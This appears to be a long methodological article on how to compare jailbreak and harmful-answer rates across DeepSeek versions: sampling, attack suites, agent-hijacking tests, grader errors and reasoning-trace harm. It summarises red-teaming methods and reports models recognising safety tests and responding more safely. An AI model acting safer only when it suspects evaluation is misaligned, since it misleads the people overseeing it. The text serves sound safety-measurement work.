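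A reader could not have learned this from the totals alone. If the two versions had never given harmful answers to the same request, b would be 18 and c would be 10. The totals would be the same, but χ² would be only 2.3 and the exact probability about 18%. Testers who want others to compare later versions with their results should therefore publish the label for each request, if necessary under a code number that doesn't reveal the request.

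Sending each request to each version several times reduces the effect of random sampling and makes the comparison more precise. For each request, the tester then calculates each version's share of harmful answers and takes the difference between them. The tester averages these differences across requests and calculates the margin of error.

Repeating a request does not increase the number of different requests tested. Suppose a tester sends each of 50 requests 20 times, and 200 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. If the model always answered 10 of the requests harmfully and always refused the other 40, the 19 repetitions of each request added no information about other harmful requests. The correct interval is then 11–33%, based on 10 out of 50. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly narrow it to about 18–23%.

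For m requests with k answers each, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

B / m + W / (m × k)

B is the variance in the rate of harmful answers between requests, and W is the average variance between answers to the same request. More repetitions reduce only the error from W, while more requests reduce the error from both. Repetition is useful for measuring how a model behaves on a particular set of requests, especially at high temperatures. For a claim about harmful requests in general, asking 1,000 different requests once each is usually much better than asking 50 requests 20 times each.

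## Changing test questions and attack suites

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but only for requests like the ones in the sample. Testers choose their own questions and jailbreaks, and the first groups to test R1, in early 2025, chose very different ones. The shares of harmful results they published range from 0% to 100%.

### Three early tests of R1

Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviors. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request and succeeded on all 50.

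In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) used their own tool, ASTRAL, which has a language model write the harmful requests. It wrote three requests for each combination of 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five forms of persuasion, 1,260 in all.

The China Unicom team that tested the distilled models also compared V3 with the full R1 in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They used a Chinese benchmark that follows a government standard for AI services.

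| | Cisco | Arrieta and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | R1 | The 70-billion-parameter distilled model | R1 and V3 |
| Questions | 50 from HarmBench | 1,260 new requests from November 2024 | Multiple-choice and open questions in Chinese |
| Attack | Automated search for a jailbreak | No jailbreak search, but varied styles and persuasion | None |
| Access route | Not stated | Local copy, run with the program Ollama | Not stated |
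| What the score counts | Requests for which the search found a jailbreak | Answers that people confirmed as unsafe | Correct choices, refusals and harmful answers |
| Result | 100% | 12.0% (151 answers) | R1: 71.4% correct, 67.6% refused, 0% harmful. V3: 84.2%, 59.8% and 0.4% |

The results differ widely for several reasons. Cisco counted a request as a success once its program found a jailbreak that worked, however many had failed before, while Arrieta and colleagues counted single answers. The full R1 was too large for their computer, so their 12% is for a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. Their copy was probably quantized, since 70 billion weights at 16 bits take up about 140 gigabytes and their graphics card had 48.

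Cisco set the temperature to zero but did not report how it accessed R1. If its requests went through DeepSeek's API, that setting had no effect. The access route for the Chinese test is also missing, so readers can't tell whether a service filter removed some of R1's answers.

Even within one test, the mix of questions strongly affects how safe a model appears. In the ASTRAL test, a third of the requests used slang or uncommon dialects, but these produced only about 12 of the 151 unsafe answers. The unsafe rate was about 3% for those two styles and 17% for the other four, which included technical language and role-play.

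The subject of the questions has a similar effect in the Chinese test. R1 refused 94% of the questions about what the benchmark calls violations of values, but only 32% of those about discrimination. A test with equal numbers of both would give a refusal rate of 63%. If 80% of its questions were about discrimination, the rate would be 44%.

The Chinese results are also mixed. R1 was 12.8 points worse than V3 at recognizing risky content in multiple-choice questions, but its refusal rate on the open questions was 7.8 points higher. The multiple-choice questions test what a model can identify, while the open questions test what it does, so averaging the two results wouldn't show which version was safer.

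### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general rule for such cases. A published attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and a tester can define that quantity with a threat model, which has three parts:

- s, the standard for what counts as a harmful answer
- D, the range of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent
- C, the conditions, including the attacker's resources and the attacks allowed

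The quantity is then

α = the probability that an attacker working under C gets an answer that meets s, for a request drawn at random from D

Comparing two success rates is sound if the quantities are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. A statistically significant difference isn't enough. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading, however many patients took part.

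Chouldechova and colleagues found that kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The newer method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the newer method produced 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one produced a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

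They then sent each of 160 requests 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model, at a very high temperature and without any jailbreak. At least one of the 50 answers succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method scored 88%, but with a different grader. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may therefore come from the number of attempts.

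The questions can also fail to represent D. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Ten of them were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in the other seven. A new model that answered more of the harmless requests would be more useful but get a worse safety score.

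Later work supports the argument. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one method led another by 32 points on a small model but trailed it by 50 after the researchers limited both to five answers per request. They also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the limit alone may not explain the reversal. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that the success rate of even a single named jailbreak varies substantially with the attack's settings, and that researchers should publish the spread across settings as well as the rate.

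By this standard, Cisco's 100% and ASTRAL's 12% can't be compared, because the tests differ in all three parts of the threat model and in the model tested. Cisco's result is still strong evidence that an automated search could get past R1's refusals on a wide range of subjects for less than $50 in total. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to tests meant only to show that a failure is possible.

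Chouldechova and colleagues hold that a comparison is meaningful only if the quantities are comparable. But when a mismatch works in a known direction, one result can sometimes set a limit on the comparable quantity. Suppose an old version answers 60% of a set of requests harmfully on the first attempt, and a new version answers 40% of the same requests harmfully at least once in 25 attempts. Twenty-five attempts are a harder test than one, so if the attack and grader are the same, the new version's first-attempt rate can't be above 40%. That is at least 20 points lower than the old version's rate on those requests.

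### Picking the best of many jailbreaks

CAISI used a private set of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks in its July 2026 assessment, which included DeepSeek V4. It first sent the requests without a jailbreak, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for whichever worked best against each model. Its 2025 test used "a common jailbreaking technique", so a V4 score from the 2026 test and the 94% for R1-0528 don't measure the same thing.

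Choosing the best attack for each model makes sense because real attackers also drop methods that fail. Testing every model with the same jailbreak could make one look safe only because that jailbreak happens to work poorly on it. But choosing the best attack makes the score depend on how many jailbreaks the tester collected.

The table below shows average scores for a hypothetical model that never changes, tested on 30 requests. In the first and last columns, every jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each request. In the middle column, one jailbreak in ten works 80% of the time and the rest work 10% of the time. The calculation for that column ignores random variation on individual requests.

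| Jailbreaks in the suite | Best one for the model, all equally good | Best one for the model, one in ten much stronger | Any jailbreak that works on each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 30 | 36% | 77% | 99.9% |

The first column rises purely by luck. With only 30 requests, some jailbreaks will score well above 20% by chance, and the tester picks the luckiest. The middle column rises because a larger suite is more likely to contain one of the strong jailbreaks. For that column, the chance of having at least one in a suite of m is 1 − 0.9^m, so the score is

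10% + 70% × (1 − 0.9^m)

This increase reflects a real advantage for an attacker with the larger collection, but it isn't evidence that the model changed. The last column rises fastest. It counts a request if any jailbreak in the suite works on it, which is similar to what Cisco counted.

Testers can remove the luck by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. In the example, this would bring the first column back to 20% and leave the middle column almost unchanged. CAISI did this in its agent hijacking test, which covered four malicious tasks and three places to hide the attacker's instructions: emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks on a development set, then measured it on a separate test set.

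CAISI doesn't mention using separate data to choose and score the 30 cyber jailbreaks. If it used the same 30 requests for both, some of each model's score may be due to luck. This effect should be largest for models that several jailbreaks break about equally often, and small for a model that one jailbreak breaks far more often than the others.

The simplest way to keep scores comparable over time is to run the same suite on the old and new versions and publish the result for every jailbreak. If someone later adds ten jailbreaks to a suite of 30, they can then recalculate the score for the original 30.

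### How questions and attacks age

An unchanged test suite can become easier for newer models. Arrieta and colleagues warn that developers may train new models on published safety questions. A model can then learn to refuse those questions without becoming better at refusing similar ones. The team built ASTRAL to write new requests for this reason, but its requests from November 2024 are now old too, and many refer to that year's US elections.

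A model's safety scores may improve even if it has never seen the test questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on artificial documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, though nothing they wrote suggested that they had noticed a test. Public descriptions of HarmBench and similar tests could have the same effect on later DeepSeek versions, but nobody has shown this.

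CAISI's capability results suggest that public tests can overstate a model's ability. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 73.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of 7.4 points. On CAISI's private software test, they scored 43.8% and 78.0%, a gap of 34.2 points. The wider gap doesn't prove that V4 Pro had trained on the public problems, because the private test may be better at separating strong models. CAISI's cyber requests are also private, but the 30 jailbreaks it combined them with are public, so developers can train models to resist them.

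Old jailbreaks can therefore make a new model look safer than it is. CAISI's hijacking experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how large the error can be. Anthropic's upgraded version of the model was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model. CAISI reports that the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it.

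The jump from 11% to 81% came from changing the attacks on the same model. A tester who had used the old attacks on the old version and the new attacks on the upgrade might have concluded that Anthropic had made its model much less secure. With only the old attacks, the tester would have seen a clear improvement and missed the remaining weakness.

Some attacks keep working on newer versions. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for V4 Pro's predecessor worked on V4 Pro without changes. Testers therefore have to check whether old attacks still work on each new version.

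### Scores near 0% or 100%

An attack that nearly always succeeds can't show much further decline in safety. Cisco's attack succeeded on all 50 requests to R1, so a later version could not score worse. The result also separated R1 from some of its rivals less clearly than the headline suggested. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that the same attack succeeded 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time on four other models. A rate of 96% is 48 requests out of 50, so R1 did worse than the weakest of the others by two requests, a difference that could easily be chance.

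A formula that CAISI uses for capability scores helps to show the problem. In item response theory, which comes from research on school and psychological tests, the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Applied to jailbreaks, the ability belongs to the attack, with strength a, and the difficulty is the model's resistance, r:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − r)))

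Suppose a new version's resistance is higher by exactly 1. The effect on the score depends on how strong the attack was to begin with:

| a − r for the old version | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 points |

The same improvement in the model looks large with a moderate attack and almost disappears with a very strong one. With 50 requests, a tester could not realistically detect a fall of 1.1 points. The success rates of 98–100% that Struppek and colleagues report on V4 Pro show that its safeguards were weak under those attacks, but not whether they were slightly better or worse than those of an earlier version with a similar score.

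The same thing happens near 0%. If two versions refuse every direct request, the test can't show which would comply first under stronger attacks. A trend test needs attacks of several strengths so that some scores fall in the middle. Testers can also record how much effort each success took. A version that complies after 200 attempts is harder to break than one that complies after two, even if both end with a 100% attack success rate.

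### Models that recognize a test

Test questions often look different from ordinary conversations, and some models write in their reasoning traces that a prompt seems to be a test. Researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. If models refuse more when they detect a test, a newer version that detects tests more often will seem safer even if it responds to real users the same way the older version did.

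There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects safety comparisons over time. Work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, described by Bharadwaj on the research site Alignment Forum, found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety.

Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* summarizes two studies from 2026. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating that it was being tested caused Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on one safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found only a limited effect. The effect could well depend on the model and the benchmark, so a finding about Kimi may not apply to DeepSeek.

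V4 Pro seems less likely than some of its Chinese rivals to recognize a safety test and respond differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. V4 Pro scored 17% on its measure of this behavior, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 60% for Kimi K2.6. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. If they are right, a later DeepSeek model with better reasoning may recognize more tests.

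A simple calculation shows what that could do to a trend. Let w be the share of requests that the model recognizes as tests, h₁ the rate of harmful answers to those and h₀ the rate for the others:

S = w × h₁ + (1 − w) × h₀

Suppose an old and a new version both answer 10% of the harmful requests they recognize as tests (h₁) and 40% of those they don't (h₀). If the old version recognizes 17% of the requests and the new one recognizes 60%, the score falls from 34.9% to 22%, even though the new version is just as likely to answer a harmful request when it doesn't suspect a test. The 10% and 40% are made up, and the 17% and 60% are Neo Research's figures for fictional scenarios, not direct harmful requests.

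For each DeepSeek version, testers can publish the share of reasoning traces in which the model mentions being tested. This share is only a minimum estimate of how often the model recognizes a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a model can recognize a test without saying so, and that recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate. A newer version that mentions tests less often may therefore still recognize them.

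### Fixed questions and fresh attacks

Testers can follow a series of models with two kinds of test. Anchor items are requests and attacks that stay the same for every version. Testers develop adaptive attacks against each version separately, learning from its answers.

Anchor items are better for measuring a difference between versions, because a change in the score can't come from a change in the questions. They also allow the prompt-by-prompt comparison described in the previous section. But they measure resistance only to the attacks in the set, and models can learn the items.

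Open weights offer a good way around that last problem. The anchor items don't have to date from 2025, because a tester can still run R1 today. If a tester writes new requests after the newest version's release, they can't be in the training data of that version or any earlier one. Running them on all the downloaded checkpoints gives a trend going back to V3. Local testing also keeps the requests private, whereas sending them to DeepSeek's API would give the company a copy.

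The set should include more than one kind of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested leading closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations. The models' ranking on both kinds of test together differed from their ranking on either one alone. A DeepSeek version could likewise improve against single prompts but not against persistent users.

Adaptive attacks are better for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve. CAISI's 2026 hijacking test used both public and adaptive attacks. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so it looked fully secure on those alone. For one malicious task, CAISI also ran an automated system that searched for new attacks suited to each model. It plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of attacks tried, and repeated the search five times to show how much results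 varied. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed US models.

Such a curve is more useful for tracking a trend than a single percentage because it shows the effort behind each score. But it can't be compared directly with a curve from an earlier year if the search program has improved since then. The tester has to run the current program on the old versions too, with the same budget for each.

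A hypothetical example shows why it helps to test each set of attacks on both versions:

| | Attacks developed on the old version | Attacks developed on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 75% |
| New version | 30% | 70% |

The success rate falls by 50 points with the old attacks, but by only 10, from 80% to 70%, with attacks developed separately for each version. In this case the developer has fixed most of the known weaknesses, but an attacker who looks for new ones succeeds almost as often as before.

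The uneven pattern in the table is realistic. CAISI helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. So if a new DeepSeek version is more robust than the last, reusing attacks developed on the older version will tend to exaggerate the improvement.

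## How answers are graded

Two testers who send the same requests to the same checkpoint can still publish different scores, because the graders who label the answers follow different instructions about what counts as harmful, and all graders make mistakes.

### What a grader has to decide

Many answers are neither plainly harmful nor plainly safe, and even a refusal can count in more than one way.

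| What the model or service returns | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|
| A refusal | Whether it is as good as a safe answer |
| A relevant answer with a warning | Whether the warning is enough to make it safe |
| Partial help | How much detail makes an answer harmful |
| Useless compliance: the model agrees to help but gives nothing usable | Whether willingness counts, or only usable content |
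| An answer that a filter withdraws | Whether to count it as safe, as a refusal or not at all |
| Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal | Whether the reasoning trace is part of the answer |

Studies differ widely in how they grade answers that comply with a harmful request but give no usable help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic graders, people rated answers on a five-level scale: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The last three levels counted as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked, because the raters were judging the model's willingness to help. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as a grader and tells it to mark an answer unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details.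 An answer that begins with "Sure" and then offers nothing is therefore graded safe. If a new version stayed just as willing to help but wrote vaguer instructions, its score could improve under the second rule and stay the same under the first.

CAISI measured both compliance and detail in its July 2026 assessment. Model graders determined the share of responses that were "fully compliant" with the request. CAISI also used a rubric for each question to calculate the percentage of relevant keywords in each response. On malicious cyber requests, the most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, so a compliance rate alone can exaggerate what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. The keyword percentage doesn't measure whether the information is correct, and CAISI notes that its biology test does not assess accuracy.

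In 2025, NIST reported that R1-0528 "responded to" 94% of requests. If that figure includes partial answers, a later DeepSeek model could score lower under the "fully compliant" rule, which excludes them, without being any safer.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how harmful an answer is. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had V3 and R1 try to deceive another model in simulated phishing conversations. Both models attacked in every conversation, so each had a safety score of 0%. But when an automatic grader rated their skill from 0 to 5, V3 scored 2.17 and R1 scored 2.89.

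### HarmBench scores for V3 and R1

A table in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how much such choices can affect a comparison between two versions. DeepSeek tested both models on HarmBench, the public collection that Cisco also used, with and without its service filter. It scored R1 once with the reasoning trace included and once with the trace hidden. The scores are percentages of safe results, so higher is better:

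| | V3 | R1, reasoning hidden | R1, reasoning graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.0 | 58.0 | 35.0 |
| With filter | 96.0 | 96.3 | 89.3 |

Without the filter, V3 is safer than R1 by 9 points when the grader is given only R1's final answer, and by 32 points when it is also given the reasoning. With the filter, R1 is safer by 0.3 points when the grader is given only the final answer, but V3 is safer by 6.7 points when the reasoning is included.

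R1's 0.3-point lead is too small to mean anything, since it amounts to about one request if DeepSeek used all 400 in HarmBench. But the same table supports both the claim that R1 is as safe as V3 and the claim that it is much less safe.

DeepSeek also averaged HarmBench with five other public benchmarks, which makes the difference look smaller. On those five, V3 averages 96.4, and R1 averages 96.0 with its reasoning hidden and 96.1 with its reasoning graded. When the unfiltered HarmBench scores are included, the averages fall to 91.5 for V3 and 85.9 for R1 with its reasoning graded. The 32-point gap on HarmBench shrinks to 5.6 points in the overall average.

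DeepSeek replaced HarmBench's grader, which is based on the small model Llama-2-13B, with GPT-4o because it found the original unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* supports that decision. On direct requests, HarmBench's grader correctly labeled only 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's, in samples where guessing would have been right half the time. Because of the change, however, DeepSeek's scores are not comparable with HarmBench results from testers who kept the original grader.

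DeepSeek attributes much of R1's low score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 did not refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". DeepSeek writes that R1 was consistently strong in other safety categories, but it doesn't publish the HarmBench scores by category. If a quarter of the requests concerned copyright and R1 failed all of them, its score on the rest would be 58 out of 75, or 77%, compared with 58% overall. A reader worried about weapons or cybercrime would need the score that excludes copyright requests.

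Copyright requests explain V3's lead only if R1 reproduced protected text more often than V3 did. They may also explain some of the 23 points that R1 loses when its reasoning is graded, since R1 could write out lyrics while planning an answer. DeepSeek doesn't provide the data to check either.

### Refusals and blocked answers

DeepSeek counted answers blocked by a filter as safe on HarmBench, and R1's tiny lead may depend on that decision. Suppose the filter blocked only answers that GPT-4o would have labeled unsafe. It then blocked 29.0% of V3's answers and 38.3% of R1's final answers. Leaving the blocked answers out gives

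V3: 67.0 / 71.0 = 94.4%

R1: 58.0 / 61.7 = 94.0%

and V3 is slightly ahead.

On its own questions, DeepSeek labeled rejections separately. It prefers answers that explain the risk, which is why a rejection earned 4 points, against 5 for a safe answer, in its 50-language test. The table applies that rule and two others to the labels from DeepSeek's direct requests in Chinese and English. All scores are percentages of the maximum:

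| | Rejections count as safe | 5, 4 and 0 points | Only safe answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 91.0 | 80.9 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 88.6 | 85.7 |
| R1, no filter | 74.8 | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| R1, with filter | 91.5 | 86.0 | 64.2 |

With the filter, R1 comes first if rejections count as safe, second under the points system and third if only safe answers count.

The first rule suits a study of misuse, because someone looking for help with a crime gets nothing useful from a refusal. The other rules make more sense for a public chatbot, where a person who asks about self-harm may need a careful answer. Publishing the share of answers with each of the three labels lets readers apply whichever rule fits their question.

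### Harm in the reasoning trace

Whether to grade the reasoning depends mainly on who can read it. Anyone running the downloaded weights can see R1's whole trace, so a misuse test should include it. If a product hides the trace, grading only the final answer better reflects what users receive. V3 writes no separate trace, so grading R1's trace gives R1 more text that could fail the test, but an attacker may also find that text useful.

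Zhou and colleagues graded R1's traces and final answers separately, using GPT-4o and the same instructions. These are the percentages labeled safe:

| Test | Final answer | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, based on company policies and government rules | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2 | 18.9 |

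The trace was less safe in every test, by 2.6 to 14.3 points. The largest gap is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives an attack success rate of 73.9% on the WildGuard jailbreaks, which implies only 26.1% of the answers were safe.

Zhou and colleagues describe two patterns behind these gaps. In the first, R1 works through harmful details, then identifies the problem and refuses. In the second, it identifies the risk early and looks for a harmless way to help, but mentions some related information while doing so. They consider the first more serious, but a single "unsafe" label can cover both.

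In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labeled traces sentence by sentence. A statement that an activity is illegal can be a sign of caution if the model then refuses, or an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. The 1,018 traces came from four open-weight models, including two distilled R1 models. About 69% of the sentences contributed to harm and 8.5% worked against it. The study included only traces that earlier researchers had labeled harmful or partly harmful, so these figures don't show how often the models reason harmfully.

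Automatic graders also do worse on reasoning traces than on final answers. Kakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which two common moderation tools scored up to 20 F1 points lower on reasoning traces. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a grader flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models designed to detect unsafe text. Fourteen did best on prompts, less well on final answers and worst on traces. The best detector for traces scored 86.1 on final answers and 84.3 on traces, but the drop was much larger for some others, such as Qwen3Guard-8B, which fell from 83.6 to 75.7. The reference labels came mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so these scores largely measure agreement with other models rather than with people.

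If GPT-4o has the same difficulty, R1's score of 35.0 with its reasoning graded is less certain than its 58.0 with the reasoning hidden.

### How grader errors change a score

Let p be the true share of harmful answers. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. The reported rate includes the harmful answers it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

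observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose an old and a new version each give 300 harmful answers out of 1,000, but the testers use different graders:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version's grader | 95% | 95% | 285 | 35 | 32.0% |
| New version's grader | 70% | 98% | 210 | 14 | 22.4% |

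The rate seems to fall by almost 10 points, although the true rate is 30% for both versions.

Using the same grader for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its errors can depend on how a model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both answer harmfully 50% of the time and a grader correctly grades 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. The grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones. For the second system, the figures are 90% and 30%. The researchers also cite a real case in which graders often mistook the distinctive safe answers of an older model, Claude 2.1, for harmful ones. A new DeepSeek version with a different style of refusal could cause the same problem.

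High agreement with human judgments therefore doesn't guarantee a correct comparison between models. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's labels matched human judgments in more than 95% of a sample from its own tests. If agreement was exactly 95% for each model, the true unsafe rates could differ from the reported ones by up to 5 points in either direction. On direct requests without the filter, R1's true rate could be 20.2% instead of 25.2%, and V3's could be 22.6% instead of 17.6%, which would reverse their order. For that to happen, GPT-4o would have to label safe R1 answers as unsafe and unsafe V3 answers as safe. Errors of this size can't explain the 49.5-point gap under jailbreaks, but DeepSeek gives no separate agreement rate for the revised instructions it used there.

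Testers can also misjudge the direction of their grader's errors. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), safety experts checked 270 automatically graded answers and found that the grader had missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.7%, which is 10 divided by all 270 answers. But its other figures imply that only about 75 answers were safe, so the grader wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

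The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. That fits the checked sample, where most answers were unsafe, but it doesn't fit every result. With both error rates at 13%, the grader underestimates the attack success rate when more than half the answers are harmful and overestimates it when fewer than half are. If the true rate were 30%, the measured rate would be about 35%.

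Other graders are clearly too strict. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, the grader flagged 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The sample's unsafe rate would be 45.2% by the grader's labels, but it was 37.2% by human labels.

### Correcting for the errors

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

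p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hypothetical graders above, this gives (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 30% and (0.224 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.68 = 30%, so the false improvement disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval.

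To use the formula, the tester needs a sample of answers labeled by people to estimate the two error rates. The corrected rate can be badly wrong if the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. When the denominator is 0.9, an error of 2 percentage points in the observed rate becomes 2.2 points in the corrected rate, and when it is 0.2, the same error becomes 10 points. For a grader that guesses at random, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The formula can also produce an impossible result. If a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity reports a rate of 3%, the corrected rate is −2.2%.

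A grader's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that false deficit to 33.0 points. The grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers, with a sum of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma's.

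Estimating the grader's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left a margin of error too wide to be useful. Another method starts with human labels of each model's own answers and uses the automatic grader to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. These results come from exam questions, but a correction measured on R1's answers could also fail on V4 Pro's if the grader's error rates differ between the two models.

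Answers to jailbreak prompts are particularly hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models, with most of the answers given under attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly better than chance. An accuracy of 55% on such a sample means that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.10, so correcting for grader error would multiply any error in the observed rate by ten. Combining the graders didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

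These results probably make graders look worse than they are in a normal test. People labeled only answers that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The study didn't include GPT-4o as a grader or any DeepSeek model, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's own labels are unreliable.

False alarms inflate the reported attack success rate more when testers make repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If a tester tries each request 25 times and counts the attack as successful when any answer is flagged, the reported success rate will be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for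 false alarms.

A tester comparing DeepSeek versions can save every output, including the reasoning traces, and grade them all again with the same grader and instructions. People should then label a random sample from each version without knowing which version produced each answer. The sample has to include answers the grader marked safe, because otherwise the tester can't estimate how many harmful answers the grader missed.

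## Claims about the releases from V3 and R1 to V3.2

Published tests bear on three claims about DeepSeek's releases between December 2024 and December 2025: that R1 was less safe than V3, that R1-0528 improved on R1 but V3.1 did not continue the gain, and that V3.2 was safer or less safe than the models before it. Because so many conditions can move a score, a claim of this kind should meet three requirements:

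1. The same tester gave both versions the same questions and attacks, reached them by the same route and used the same grader.
2. The gap is larger than chance could explain.
3. At least one independent test, with its own questions, found a change in the same direction.

Matched conditions remove the confounds, but the test itself can still be flawed. For example, its jailbreaks may happen to work better against one version, and probably only a test with different jailbreaks would reveal that. Even a claim that meets all three requirements establishes only the direction of a change, and the size still depends on the questions and attacks used.

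*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives an example of a comparison that fails. Jailbreaks raised the tested models' average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 points, compared with 19.8 points in the previous edition. The paper warns that the smaller increase isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, questions, attacks and graders had changed between editions.

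### R1 and V3 on direct requests

DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 with the same questions and grader, and without the service filter. R1's unsafe rate was higher than V3's by more than chance could explain. This result is more credible because it goes against DeepSeek's interest in making its models look good.

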